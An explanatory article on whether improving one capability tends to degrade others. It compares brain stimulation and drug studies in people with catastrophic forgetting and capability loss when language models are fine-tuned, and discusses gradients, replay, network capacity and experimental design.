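# Whether boosting one capability tends to degrade others, in brains and in fine-tuned models

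## What it means for one capability to cost another

A capability is something that a person, an animal or a computer model can do, and researchers measure it by performance on a set of tasks. Two capabilities trade off when the change that improves one also worsens the other. Neuroscientists look for trade-offs when they try to improve a mental function in healthy people, for example with drugs or electrical stimulation. Machine-learning researchers encounter them when they further train a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) on a narrow task.

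In an experiment published in 2013, Roi Cohen Kadosh and Teresa Iuculano of the University of Oxford ran a weak electric current through the scalps of volunteers learning a set of made-up numerals. According to MIT Technology Review's *Brain-Boosting Technique Might Help Some Functions While Hurting Others* (2013), volunteers stimulated over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, learned the numerals best but were worst at automaticity, the ability to use them without thinking.

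The gain and loss were more unequal in a fine-tuned language model. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026, *InstructReplay*) trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open language model, on questions and answers drawn from new biomedical articles. Its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase letters", fell from 71% to 9%.

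In each case, a change aimed at one capability also affected another. The question is when and why this happens. The scores from brains and models look alike, but that alone doesn't show that the same process produced them. Passing a current through the scalp and training a model are very different interventions, and the word "cost" is imprecise.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The language model SmolLM3-3B has about three billion weights. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

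The size of the mistake needs a number as well, and this is the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on it; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6. Over a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$, the losses add up:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

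where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

Next the training program works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the slope for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. The program usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples before it takes a step, then repeats this many thousands of times.

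Nothing in this procedure protects the network's existing capabilities. The loss is computed only on the examples in the batch, but training changes weights that the network also uses for its other tasks.

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an immense number of examples over weeks or months. Everything the developer does to the weights afterwards is post-training. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set of data to add or change a capability. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate supplied example answers, using the loss above. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the program rewards the good ones.

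Researchers call a model's current way of choosing outputs its policy, so training on text the model has just produced is on-policy, and training on answers written by others is off-policy. Several groups have argued that on-policy training is what lets a model learn without losing old capabilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this and think the learning rate explains much of the apparent difference between the two.

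### What counts as enhancement in a brain

*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (Colzato, Hommel and Beste, 2020) defines cognitive enhancement as the use of any legal means to improve cognition and action in healthy individuals. Its examples include training, brain stimulation, drugs, video games and neurofeedback; in animals, researchers can also use genetic changes. The restriction to healthy subjects matters because a drug's success in returning a patient to normal is weak evidence about whether a normal brain can be improved.

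Practice is the method closest to fine-tuning, since it works by repeated attempts at the task itself. Stimulation is much less similar. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition* (Lazzaro, Fucà and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common form, in which the experimenter applies a direct current of 0.5 to 2 milliamperes. This is too weak to make neurons fire by itself, but it brings neurons under the positive electrode closer to firing and moves those under the negative electrode further from it. The current carries no information about the task, so its effect depends on what the person is practising at the time. Drugs are even less specific, because they change the level of chemical messengers that many functions share. Timing can also reverse a drug's effect. Valium impairs memory when people take it before learning something and helps when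 they take it afterwards.

A gradient step, by contrast, goes straight to the stored weights, in a direction computed from the task, and the change stays until further training undoes it. The human counterpart of an enhancing drug might be closer to changing a setting on a running model than to retraining it. (The analogy is rough, since stimulation during practice can leave lasting effects on what people learn.)

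### Five kinds of cost

A lower score on some other test can have several causes, which call for different remedies. In networks, the most obvious cause is overwriting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model of two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed, a severe loss usually called catastrophic forgetting. They then repeated the experiment with replay, which means mixing old material into the new training. They used examples that the model itself had generated, and the forgetting disappeared. So the network had room for all four tasks, but ordinary training had overwritten the earlier ones.

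Sometimes a model has no spare capacity for a new skill. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at most three megabytes for a model of six million weights. They pretrained one such model on 17,000 tokens per weight, close to saturation, and another on only 20, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the saturated one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay.

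Colzato and colleagues similarly claim that because the brain has limited capacity, improving one function must mean some loss in another. But this follows only if the brain is already using all of its capacity. The lightly trained network also had limited capacity, yet it gained one capability without losing another. Brem, Fried and colleagues (2014) examined this "net zero-sum" idea, which is modeled on the conservation of energy, and judged it helpful only if its limits are tightly defined.

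An enhancer can also do harm by raising the level of a chemical messenger too far. Many functions work best at a medium level of some messenger, so performance plotted against level forms an inverted U. Raising the level then helps someone who starts low, does little for someone in the middle and harms someone who starts high. Colzato and colleagues illustrate this with a brainstorming task. Researchers use blink rate as a marker of the messenger dopamine, and people who blinked at a medium rate did better than people who blinked rarely or often. Good mood, which probably raises dopamine, improved the scores of low blinkers but did not change those of medium blinkers. The evidence that too high a level does harm therefore comes from comparing different people, which is weaker than seeing someone get worse after their level is raised. An inverted U within one function is also not strictly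 a trade-off, because the person whose level rises too far gains nothing in exchange. It matters here mainly because it can look like a trade-off, or hide one, when a study averages over people with different starting levels.

SmolLM3's collapse on IFEval seems to be a different case, a change in default behaviour with much of the ability intact. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original model wrote 155 words. The fine-tuned model wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter. Its training answers had averaged about 30 tokens, and it had apparently learned to answer briefly everywhere. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by an average of only −0.4 points across three models and two subject areas. This suggests that the ability survived but doesn't prove it. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by the probabilities the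 model gave to the answer options, so the test could not detect a failure to write a proper answer, and knowing facts is a different ability from following instructions. A better test would be to reword the request and see whether the old performance returns, which would show that the model had kept the ability.

People may have defaults of this kind too. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) makes it easier to hold on to current information and harder to update it. Colzato and colleagues suggest that the drug biases people towards persistence, which would mean they can still switch, but less readily.

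Finally, improving a capability may have a drawback other than the loss of another capability. An animal that learns better could use more energy or be less fertile, and a developer can improve a model by training it for longer. Marek and colleagues found that low learning rates cause less forgetting but that, once the rate is small, the number of steps needed rises in inverse proportion, so a tenth of the rate takes ten times as many steps. No test score falls in such a case, so a study that measures only test scores will show an improvement with no drawback. The drawback may well explain why nobody had already made the improvement, though it isn't a trade-off between capabilities as defined above.

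### Gain and retention

To compare treatments, two numbers go a long way. Joshi and colleagues define both as differences from the model before fine-tuning:

$$\text{gain} = \text{new-task score after} - \text{new-task score before},$$

$$\text{retention} = \text{average score on earlier capabilities after} - \text{the same average before}.$$

A retention of zero means no net loss, and a retention of −10 means the average fell by ten points. The following table shows invented scores for two treatments of the same model or person.

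| Invented scores | Before | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Arithmetic | 80 | 79 | 88 |
| Reading | 70 | 71 | 62 |
| Following instructions | 60 | 57 | 30 |
| Average of the three older capabilities | 70 | 69 | 60 |
| Gain | | +20 | +20 |
| Retention | | −1 | −10 |

Anyone who tested only the new task would call the treatments equal. The average also understates the harm from Treatment B, which halved the score for following instructions, because a gain in arithmetic offsets part of that loss. Shi and colleagues avoid the offsetting by counting only declines and entering improvements as zero. By their measure, B loses $(0 + 8 + 30)/3 \approx 12.7$ points and A loses 1.3. Both measures are valid, but one captures net change and the other only declines, so it helps to check which one a study uses.

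Real results can resemble the invented ones. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, to choose the right software tools for a request. Of the two settings they compared, the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier capabilities. A developer who looked only at the new-task score, as is normal when only one task matters, would have picked the other setting.

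### What a study must have to show a trade-off

Showing that boosting one capability degrades another requires an untreated baseline. This is easy for a model, because researchers can save an exact copy of the old weights and test it on the same questions. People change between tests through practice, boredom or expectation, whatever the experimenter does. So brain stimulation studies include a sham group, whose members wear the electrodes and believe they are getting the current. The effect of the treatment is the difference between the two groups.

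A study also has to measure a function that the treatment did not target, because, as Colzato and colleagues point out, losses may go undetected if nobody assesses the other functions. Of the 26 studies of electrical stimulation and number skills that Lazzaro and colleagues reviewed, 20 reported improvements, but only eight tested for effects on other skills, and those eight were mostly looking for benefits that carried over. Measuring more widely can also show how far a loss extends. In the made-up numeral experiment, Time reported, stimulation did not affect performance with ordinary numbers.

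An apparent loss can also be due to chance. That experiment divided 19 volunteers among three groups, according to Gizmodo, so one or two unusual people could shift a group's average a good deal. Models can be tested on many more questions, but chance still affects the results. In one comparison, Shi and colleagues found their method 1.74 points ahead of its closest rival, with a margin of error from 5.2 points behind to 8.4 ahead, which is no evidence of a difference. They also repeated the training of the leading methods three times, since two runs of the same recipe can produce different results.

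Selective reporting is harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose a treatment has no side effects, and a team tests 20 independent untargeted functions, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one apparent loss is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the team publishes only that loss, the treatment will seem to cause a trade-off. Cohen Kadosh told MIT Technology Review that the group had not seen the same trade-off on some other tasks. Readers need such results to judge the trade-off that made the news. Researchers can guard against selective reporting by naming the tests in advance, reporting all of them and widening the margins of error to allow for their number. When they tune a treatment, they should also confirm the result on cases not used for tuning.

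A study that meets all these conditions shows that a particular treatment, at a particular strength, improved one capability and damaged another. To find out whether the improvement required the damage, researchers need to test a range of doses or settings. With Qwen2.5-7B, a gentler setting achieved nearly all of the gain and avoided most of the loss, so most of that loss came from how the model learned the task rather than from learning the task itself.

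## Theoretical reasons to expect trade-offs, and reasons they may not appear

A gentler training setting prevented most of Qwen2.5-7B's losses, but some gains might cause losses elsewhere under any setting. Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect this in brains, because an improvement with no drawbacks should already have spread. For neural networks, simple arithmetic shows how a training step on a new task affects performance on an old one, and roughly how much a network can store.

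### Why evolution has not already made us smarter

Geneticists can improve a mouse's memory by making its neurons produce more of a single receptor protein. Small mutations arise constantly in any large population. If one improved memory this simply and had no drawback, animals carrying it would find food and avoid predators a little more reliably, and so leave slightly more offspring. After enough generations, almost every member of the species would carry it. Wild animals lack this change, so something must have stopped it from spreading, probably a drawback that the experimenters did not measure.

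This reasoning applies to memory and attention because genes influence them and selection has acted on them for a very long time. It doesn't count against schooling or computers, which spread by culture. It also doesn't imply that the brain is perfect. A wider pelvis would make childbirth safer but walking less efficient, so the human pelvis is a compromise that leaves childbirth dangerous.

Psychologists who apply the argument to cognitive enhancement separate costs within a domain from costs between domains. Within a domain, too much of a useful trait makes performance worse on the very same task. Consider someone who has to decide how long to persist with one approach to a problem before trying another. Let $F(t)$ be the payoff from persisting for $t$ seconds, and let switching take $T$ seconds. The payoff per second is

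$$R(t) = \frac{F(t)}{t + T}.$$

Suppose that persisting for $t$ seconds yields a total payoff of $F(t) = 1 - e^{-0.6t}$, so returns diminish, and that a switch takes 5 seconds. Persisting for 1 second then yields 0.075 per second, 3 seconds yields 0.104 and 10 seconds only 0.067. The best time is about 2.9 seconds, after which further persistence adds payoff more slowly than the average rate. A drug that lengthened someone's persistence from 1 second to 3 would raise the payoff rate by 39%, but one that lengthened it from 3 seconds to 10 would cut the rate by 36%. An inverted U can therefore come from the structure of a task, without any assumption about brain chemistry. This would also explain reports that modafinil and amphetamines help low scorers most.

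Between domains, improving one function worsens another because the two share something, such as tissue or time. Suppose functions A and B divide a single resource, and A's share is $x$. Let A's score be $\sqrt{x}$ and B's be $\sqrt{1-x}$, so each has diminishing returns. If both matter equally, the best split is half and half, which gives each a score of 0.71. Raising A's share from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.19 to A and takes 0.26 from B. But if A's share starts at 0.2, raising it to 0.5 adds 0.26 to A and takes only 0.19 from B. If selection has already brought most people near the best split, then for them a large boost to either function will reduce the other by more than it adds.

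The examples offered for trade-offs between domains are weaker than the theoretical argument for them. One is Shereshevskii, who had a seemingly limitless memory but found faces hard to remember because their expressions kept changing. His case suggests a trade-off, but one unusual person isn't enough to show that the good memory caused the difficulty with faces. The hidden downside of an enhancement could also be a need for more food rather than a lost capability.

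### When an improvement can escape the argument

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a test for enhancements called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone proposing an enhancement should be able to answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Without a good answer, one should suspect that the enhancement has a large hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

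Some trade-offs that constrained evolution may matter less now because the environment has changed. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns the share is around 60%. A brain that needed even more energy would have been a serious risk for ancestors who were often short of food. It is hardly a drawback for people with plenty to eat, and Bostrom and Sandberg remark that many would welcome a way to burn more calories in exchange for more mental energy. Caesarean sections have similarly relaxed the limit that the birth canal once set on the size of a baby's head.

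However, the result depends heavily on what the original drawback was. Drugs that let people sleep less would easily pass the test if sleep only saved energy. But sleep has other functions, which biologists understand poorly, and the drugs might interfere with those.

People may also want something other than what selection favoured. Selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and mathematical ability may matter much more to a person than it ever contributed to that. Similarly, contraception benefits the people who use it, but we wouldn't expect selection to have produced a natural way to turn off fertility, because people who used it would tend to leave fewer descendants.

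Finally, evolution may have been unable to reach the improvement. Selection works through small inherited changes, so a better design may never appear if it requires several changes that are harmful until all are in place. An engineer can make all the changes at once, or use materials that no organism can produce. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution because, even with primitive means, evolution has often produced results that modern technology still can't match.

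An enhancement that fits one of these exceptions could be worth having and still reduce another capability. If its only drawback is that it uses more calories, no other capability falls. But Bostrom and Sandberg also suggest that people may have evolved to be too distractible for modern work, since noticing a predator at the edge of vision once mattered more than concentrating on abstract material. A drug that shifted the balance towards concentration might suit an office worker very well. It would still involve a trade-off, because the worker would notice less at the edge of vision, even though that matters less in an office.

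### Whether the brain is a zero-sum system

A stricter theory holds that any gain in one mental function must come from a loss in another. Brem and colleagues, in *Is neuroenhancement by noninvasive brain stimulation a net zero-sum proposition?*, accept this net zero-sum model only within narrow limits, but others have stated it with fewer reservations. Wokke, Talsma and Vissers (2015), in *Biasing neural network dynamics using non-invasive brain stimulation*, describe the model as treating the brain as a closed energy system, in which enhancing one function always impairs another.

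Taken literally, this is false, because blood constantly carries fuel and oxygen into the brain, so it isn't a closed system. *Neuroenhancement by noninvasive brain stimulation is not a net zero-sum proposition* (Luber, 2014) therefore calls the appeal to physics an analogy at best. Physicists can also check that energy is conserved because they measure all of it in joules, but nobody knows how many points on a memory test equal one point on an attention test, so nobody can check whether the gains and losses add up to zero.

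A more modest version of the argument still holds, because people can attend to only so much and hold only a few items in mind at any given moment. Capacity used for one item is unavailable to the rest. Colzato and colleagues base their claim that gains bring losses on these limits. They call this claim the principle of neural competition, because networks of neurons compete to process information and select actions.

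Their main application is the balance between stability (staying on the current task despite distraction) and flexibility (switching when something better turns up). The more completely someone shuts out irrelevant information, the more likely they are to miss a seemingly irrelevant sign of a better opportunity. This conflict seems to lie in the aims themselves, since even extra brain tissue wouldn't let someone ignore an event and respond to it at the same moment. But a person could still get better at telling which situations call for stability and which for flexibility, which would improve both over the course of a day. Wokke and colleagues make a related suggestion, that brain stimulation is better described as a "bias shift" than an enhancement. They also note that people seem able to adjust the balance between competing networks to suit their current goals, so a shift need not be permanent.

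Luber's reply to the zero-sum model rests partly on a review, written with a colleague, that found 62 studies in which magnetic stimulation improved performance. In 26 of them (42%), the stimulation seemed to work by suppressing a competing process, which fits the idea of reallocation. Even then, any resulting impairment was sometimes hard to find. In one task, volunteers searched for a tilted "x" among others tilted the opposite way, and their habit of mentally straightening the letters slowed them down. Stimulation apparently suppressed this habit, which they would have learned to overcome anyway.

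In the remaining studies, Luber argues, stimulation added to the resources available for the task. A standard model of quick decisions shows what this could mean. Evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the right answer at rate $v$, and the person responds when the walk reaches a boundary at distance $a$ on either side. With the noise set to 1,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

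If the boundary distance $a$ and the drift rate $v$ are both 1, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time. Halving the boundary distance cuts the time to 0.23 but also cuts accuracy to 73%, which is the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Doubling the drift rate instead cuts the time to 0.48 and raises accuracy to 98%. A treatment that makes processing more efficient can therefore improve both speed and accuracy.

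The model shows that such a gain is possible on one task, but it can't rule out worse performance on another. Neither can Luber's count, which groups studies by the most plausible explanation for the improvement.

The stronger part of the reply concerns learning. A new driver has to concentrate on every movement, whereas an experienced one can steer and talk, because practice has made the movements automatic and freed attention for other things. The brain's capacity at any one moment may be fixed, but practice changes what a person can do with it, so a zero-sum description that holds over one second can fail over a year. If Brem and colleagues want tight limits on that description, those limits should surely include the period it covers.

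Brem and Luber both later co-wrote a large expert review, *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement* (Antal, Luber and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that no one had clearly demonstrated the zero-sum theory for brain stimulation. It also questioned the experiment with made-up numerals, since the second electrode may have impaired the area beneath it. If so, the loss was a separate effect of the current, and placing the electrodes differently might avoid it. Colzato and colleagues describe their examples as "selective" proofs of principle, so the examples can show that gains sometimes come with losses but not how often.

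Trade-offs can also arise without competition. Colzato and colleagues' other principle, nonlinearity, is that performance follows an inverted U as the level of a chemical messenger rises. They add that brain regions differ in the balance of excitation and inhibition that suits them, so the same stimulation can help in one region and harm in another. A drug that reaches the whole brain could therefore improve one function and impair another, even if the two share no scarce resource, because the dose would be wrong for one of them.

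### What a training step does to an old task

For a neural network, it is possible to calculate the conflict between two tasks directly. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on an old task and $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradient on a new one. Training on the new task alone moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on the old task changes by about

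$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. A step on the new task also lowers the old loss if the sum is positive, which is called transfer, and raises it if the sum is negative, which is called interference.

Suppose a network has two weights, an old-task gradient of $(1, 0)$, a new-task gradient of $(-0.5, 1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is $-0.5$, so a training step on the new task raises the old loss by $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The new loss falls by 0.1 times the dot product of the new gradient with itself, which is $0.1 \times 1.25 = 0.125$. The conflict is in the first weight, because lowering it would reduce the old loss and raising it reduces the new one. A small change to the second weight barely affects the old loss.

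Training could therefore leave the first weight unchanged. Removing the conflicting part of the new gradient turns it into $(0, 1)$. The old loss then does not change, while the new loss falls by 0.1 instead of 0.125. Protecting the old task reduces the new task's progress in that step by a fifth, and further steps might well make up the difference.

Replay can do the same thing without anyone having to identify the conflict. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the training objective,

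$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the replayed material gets. If the replay loss has the same gradient as the old task, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 in the two-weight example gives a combined gradient of exactly $(0, 1)$. Setting it to 1 gives $(0.5, 1)$, and then both losses fall, the old one by 0.05 and the new one by 0.075. The trade-off in the original step came from training on the new task alone.

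How often real gradients conflict has to be measured. They don't point in random directions, because a model uses many of the same weights to write a letter and to answer a medical question. Training on one can therefore improve or damage the other. If two gradients did point in random directions in a network with three billion weights, they would be almost perpendicular. If they were also of equal length, the typical effect on the old loss would be around 1/55,000 of the gain on the new task.

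The formula is also limited because it describes only the slope at the starting point. A model that has finished learning an old task is near a minimum of the old loss, where the slope is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change. Any harm then comes from the curvature of the loss. Suppose the old loss rises as $2d^2$, where $d$ is the distance that training has moved the weights. Moving them by 0.05 raises the loss by 0.005, but moving them by 0.5 raises it by 0.5, a hundred times as much. So a network can forget badly even if the first steps seem harmless, and training that stays closer to the original weights may avoid most of the damage.

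### How much a network can hold

Gradients show how one training step affects an old task, and a different step might do better. Capacity is a harder limit, because no choice of steps can fit more information into the weights than they can store. Marek and colleagues trained a saturated model with six million weights, which could hold 12 to 24 million bits at 2 to 4 bits per weight. That is less than a four-thousandth of a bit for each of the 100 billion tokens in its training data. The model therefore had room for almost nothing about particular texts beyond what helped most with prediction in general.

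How much space a capability takes up depends on how the network represents it. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of about 11 bits each, or 11 million bits in total. That is nearly all of the lower estimate for the six-million-weight model. The rule for adding digits and carrying the one takes up a tiny fraction of that. So a network that switches from memorizing sums to using the rule gets better at addition and also gains space for other things, much as practice frees a driver's attention. Isolated facts, such as telephone numbers, have no rule that could replace them, so a full network can usually add them only by losing something else.

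Developers differ widely in how much spare capacity they leave in their models. According to Marek and colleagues, 7 to 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. But small models are cheaper to run, so some developers train them for much longer, up to 60,000 tokens per weight. These models should have the least spare capacity. The evidence for this comes mostly from networks of 46 million weights or fewer, and Marek and colleagues inferred how full the networks were from their size and pretraining loss, without measuring the stored information.

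### The Pareto frontier

The economic concept of a Pareto frontier helps connect these arguments. A system is on the frontier when no available change can improve one of its capabilities without making another worse. Below the frontier, at least one available change would improve a capability without making any other worse.

The invented scores below are for a drug that raises the level of a single chemical messenger. Concentration works best when the messenger is at level 6, and task-switching when it is at level 4. Each score falls by the square of the distance from its best level.

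| Messenger level | Concentration | Task-switching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 96 |
| 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 5 | 99 | 99 |
| 6 | 100 | 96 |
| 8 | 96 | 84 |

Someone at level 2 can move to level 4 and improve at both concentration and task-switching. From level 4 to level 6, concentration improves only as task-switching gets worse, so this range is the frontier. Beyond level 6, both decline. An experimenter might therefore conclude that enhancement never involves a trade-off or that it always does, depending on whether they gave the drug only to people at level 2 or only to people at level 4.

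The frontier also depends on which changes are available. A person at level 5 is on the frontier if the drug is the only option, but if that person can also practise, both scores may go up. Similarly, a larger network has a frontier further out than a smaller one's.

If natural selection has been thorough, brains may be near a frontier where improving one trait means worsening another, but those traits include food needs, fertility and safe childbirth as well as mental functions. People with enough food may therefore be able to improve one capability without losing another. Individuals also fall short of their own best for ordinary reasons, such as lack of sleep or practice. Scientific American's *Get Better at Math by Disrupting Your Brain* describes a "functional reserve", meaning that people can under certain circumstances react faster or learn more efficiently than they usually do, though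 it leaves open whether other abilities would suffer. Its main evidence is that disrupting normal brain activity sometimes improves performance. This shows that the brain was not at its best for that one task, which would also be true of a brain on the frontier. To show that it was below the frontier, an experimenter would have to find an improvement with no loss elsewhere. Highly trained people may have less room to improve, as Antal and colleagues suggest that stimulation may only worsen performance in accomplished pianists and mathematicians.

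The answer is clearer for trained models, at least at the extremes. Developers generally stop pretraining when the budget runs out, which may be long before the network reaches its capacity. The lightly trained model that learned Spanish without getting worse at English was evidently below its frontier, while the saturated version seems to have been on or close to it. Most fine-tuning also has a narrower goal than pretraining, so there is little reason to think that pretraining has already made every improvement the developer wants.

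But a model below the frontier can still lose capabilities. Some change would improve one capability without harming the others, though ordinary training on the new task may make a different change. The network that forgot how to add while learning to reverse digits had room for both. A single treatment that improves one capability and worsens none is enough to show that a system was below its frontier, provided the tests are broad enough, but repeated losses can't prove that it was on the frontier, because an untried treatment might avoid them.

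## Experiments that raise one function in people and animals

The simplest way to find out whether a loss was avoidable is to repeat the experiment with a slightly different treatment. Three years before the 2013 experiment, Roi Cohen Kadosh's group ran a very similar one with the made-up numerals, in which some of the volunteers had the electrodes the other way round.

### Reversing the electrodes

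Volunteers in both experiments learned a set of meaningless symbols by trial and error. Two symbols appeared on a screen, and the volunteer picked the one that seemed to stand for the larger number. To test whether volunteers processed these values automatically, the researchers showed two symbols, one in a larger font, and asked which was physically larger. The numbers were irrelevant to this task, but according to Time, people who know a set of numerals well find it hard to ignore what they mean. With ordinary digits, most adults take slightly longer to pick out a large 2 beside a small 4 than a large 4 beside a small 2. The researchers therefore counted the same slowing with the new symbols as a sign of success.

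In the 2013 experiment, the 19 volunteers received 20 minutes of real or sham current on each of six days. Those whose prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, was stimulated learned the symbols more slowly but came to process them more automatically. Stimulating the parietal cortex had the opposite effect.

In the earlier, smaller experiment, *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*, Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues (2010) divided 15 students into three groups of five and ran a current of 1 milliampere between the left and right parietal lobes. The students with the positive electrode on the right showed a steady slowing of 43 to 50 milliseconds from the fourth day of training. The sham group's slowing that day was only 10 milliseconds, which could easily have been chance, and it became reliable only on the last two days. The students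 with the positive electrode on the left never developed the normal pattern. Neither arrangement affected how well the students learned the symbols.

Lazzaro and colleagues report that the parietal group in 2013 had the positive electrode on the left. The results of the two experiments, each relative to a sham group, therefore compare as follows.

| Experiment | Positive electrode | Learning | Automaticity |
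|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Right parietal | No change | Better |
| 2010 | Left parietal | No change | Worse |
| 2013 | Left parietal | Better | Worse |
| 2013 | Left prefrontal | Worse | Better |

Automaticity suffered both times the positive electrode was over the left parietal lobe, but learning improved only once. With the electrodes reversed, automaticity improved with no measurable loss in learning. These results fit the concern of Antal and colleagues about the second electrode, because all four arrangements excite the tissue on one side of the head and suppress it on the other. They also lend some support to Cohen Kadosh, who told MIT Technology Review that better settings might reduce the trade-off.

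In 2010, the positive-left group's lack of slowing looks more like poor knowledge of the numerals than good concentration, even though the task asked volunteers to ignore the irrelevant number. The group was fastest when the two symbols were identical and slower whenever they differed, even if number and size agreed. Cohen Kadosh and colleagues suggest that the shapes themselves distracted these students, much as they might distract a six-year-old.

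The gain in automaticity also lasted. Four of the five students in the successful group came back six months later, and their slowing was 36 milliseconds, compared with 44 at the end of training. The gain may require repeated stimulation, though. Other researchers gave ten adults a single session with the successful arrangement and nine adults a sham. The current made people more accurate at placing the symbols on a number line but did not improve automaticity.

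### The same current in different people

Sarkar, Dowker and Cohen Kadosh (2014), in *Cognitive enhancement or cognitive cost*, compared people who were very anxious about mathematics with people who were not. Everyone received real and sham stimulation on different days, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. According to the review *Mathematics Anxiety*, the treatment was 1 milliampere for 30 minutes, with the positive electrode over the left prefrontal cortex and the negative one over the right. The aim was to help anxious people control their reaction to numbers.

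The more anxious people judged simple sums faster with the current than with sham stimulation, and the stress hormone cortisol fell in their saliva. But the same current slowed the people with little anxiety, whose cortisol fell only on the day of the sham. If the researchers had recruited volunteers without asking about anxiety, the two effects might well have cancelled out, and they would have reported that stimulation had no effect.

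In a strict trade-off, the same person gains in one ability and loses in another, so opposite effects in different people don't count. The volunteers also took a flanker test, which requires responding to a central symbol while ignoring distracting ones on either side. Real stimulation made both groups worse at it. The anxious volunteers therefore showed a strict trade-off, getting faster at arithmetic but worse at ignoring distractions, while the others got worse at both tasks.

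Magnetic stimulation has improved one function while impairing a closely related one. At a workshop that the National Academies summarized in *Enhancement of Brain Function and Performance* (2015), the neurologist Alvaro Pascual-Leone described stimulating the right prefrontal cortex, which improved working memory for words but worsened it for locations. (Working memory is the small store of information a person keeps in mind while using it.) Stimulating the parietal cortex on one side can make people better at noticing things on that side of their visual field and worse on the other. The two halves of the visual field seem to compete for attention, so this is one of the more convincing examples of competition, though a narrow one. Colzato and colleagues cite further trade-offs from stimulation experiments on mental calculation and on switching between rules.

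Some experiments produced a loss but no gain. Steenbergen, Sellaro and colleagues (2016), in *“Unfocus” on foc.us*, tested a commercial stimulation headset advertised as improving cognitive performance. They gave 24 healthy young people real and sham stimulation, and the headset made their working memory worse. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* describes tests on people with exceptional skills, including a calculator known as G.M. He was given a 120-digit number, the product of 20 six-digit primes, and had to find one of the primes as fast as he could. Stimulation with a randomly varying current changed neither his speed nor his accuracy, and it impaired some of the experts in their own field. These results suggest that the stimulation can do harm, but they don't show whether improving one function harms another, because no function improved.

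Other experiments found a gain and no loss. In one that Lazzaro and colleagues review, Cappelletti and colleagues combined five days of random-noise stimulation over the parietal lobes with training in judging which of two groups of objects is more numerous. This group improved more than people who had the training with sham stimulation, people stimulated over the motor cortex and people stimulated without training. The gain was still there four months later. The four groups did not differ on three related tests, including approximate arithmetic, so the training with stimulation neither improved nor impaired those skills.

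That is about the strongest evidence in this field that one function can improve without harming others, and the researchers had chosen the extra tests to look for benefits. The wording of such findings can also hide a loss. *Anodal high definition transcranial direct current stimulation* reports that stimulating the left parietal cortex improved addition and subtraction but had "no enhancing effect" on a test of working memory. Strictly, that phrase would be true even if working memory got worse.

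### Methylphenidate and the dopamine account

Stability and flexibility also conflict within working memory, which must keep its contents despite distractions but replace them when something more important comes along. Fallon and colleagues (2017), in *The Neurocognitive Cost of Enhancing Cognition with Methylphenidate*, measured both abilities in the same volunteers. In the task, as described by Manktelow, Menon and colleagues (2017) in *Working Memory after Traumatic Brain Injury*, people remember an item over a delay and then compare it with a test item. On some trials they had to ignore distracting information that appeared during the delay, and on others they had to replace the item they were remembering with a new one. Methylphenidate made people better at ignoring distractions and worse at replacing the item.

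This is stronger evidence for a trade-off than most of the stimulation results. Fallon and colleagues predicted the loss from a theory and designed the task to detect it, so they did not pick it out of a long list of side measures. The task was also nearly the same in both conditions, so tiredness or a general dislike of the drug is unlikely to explain the loss.

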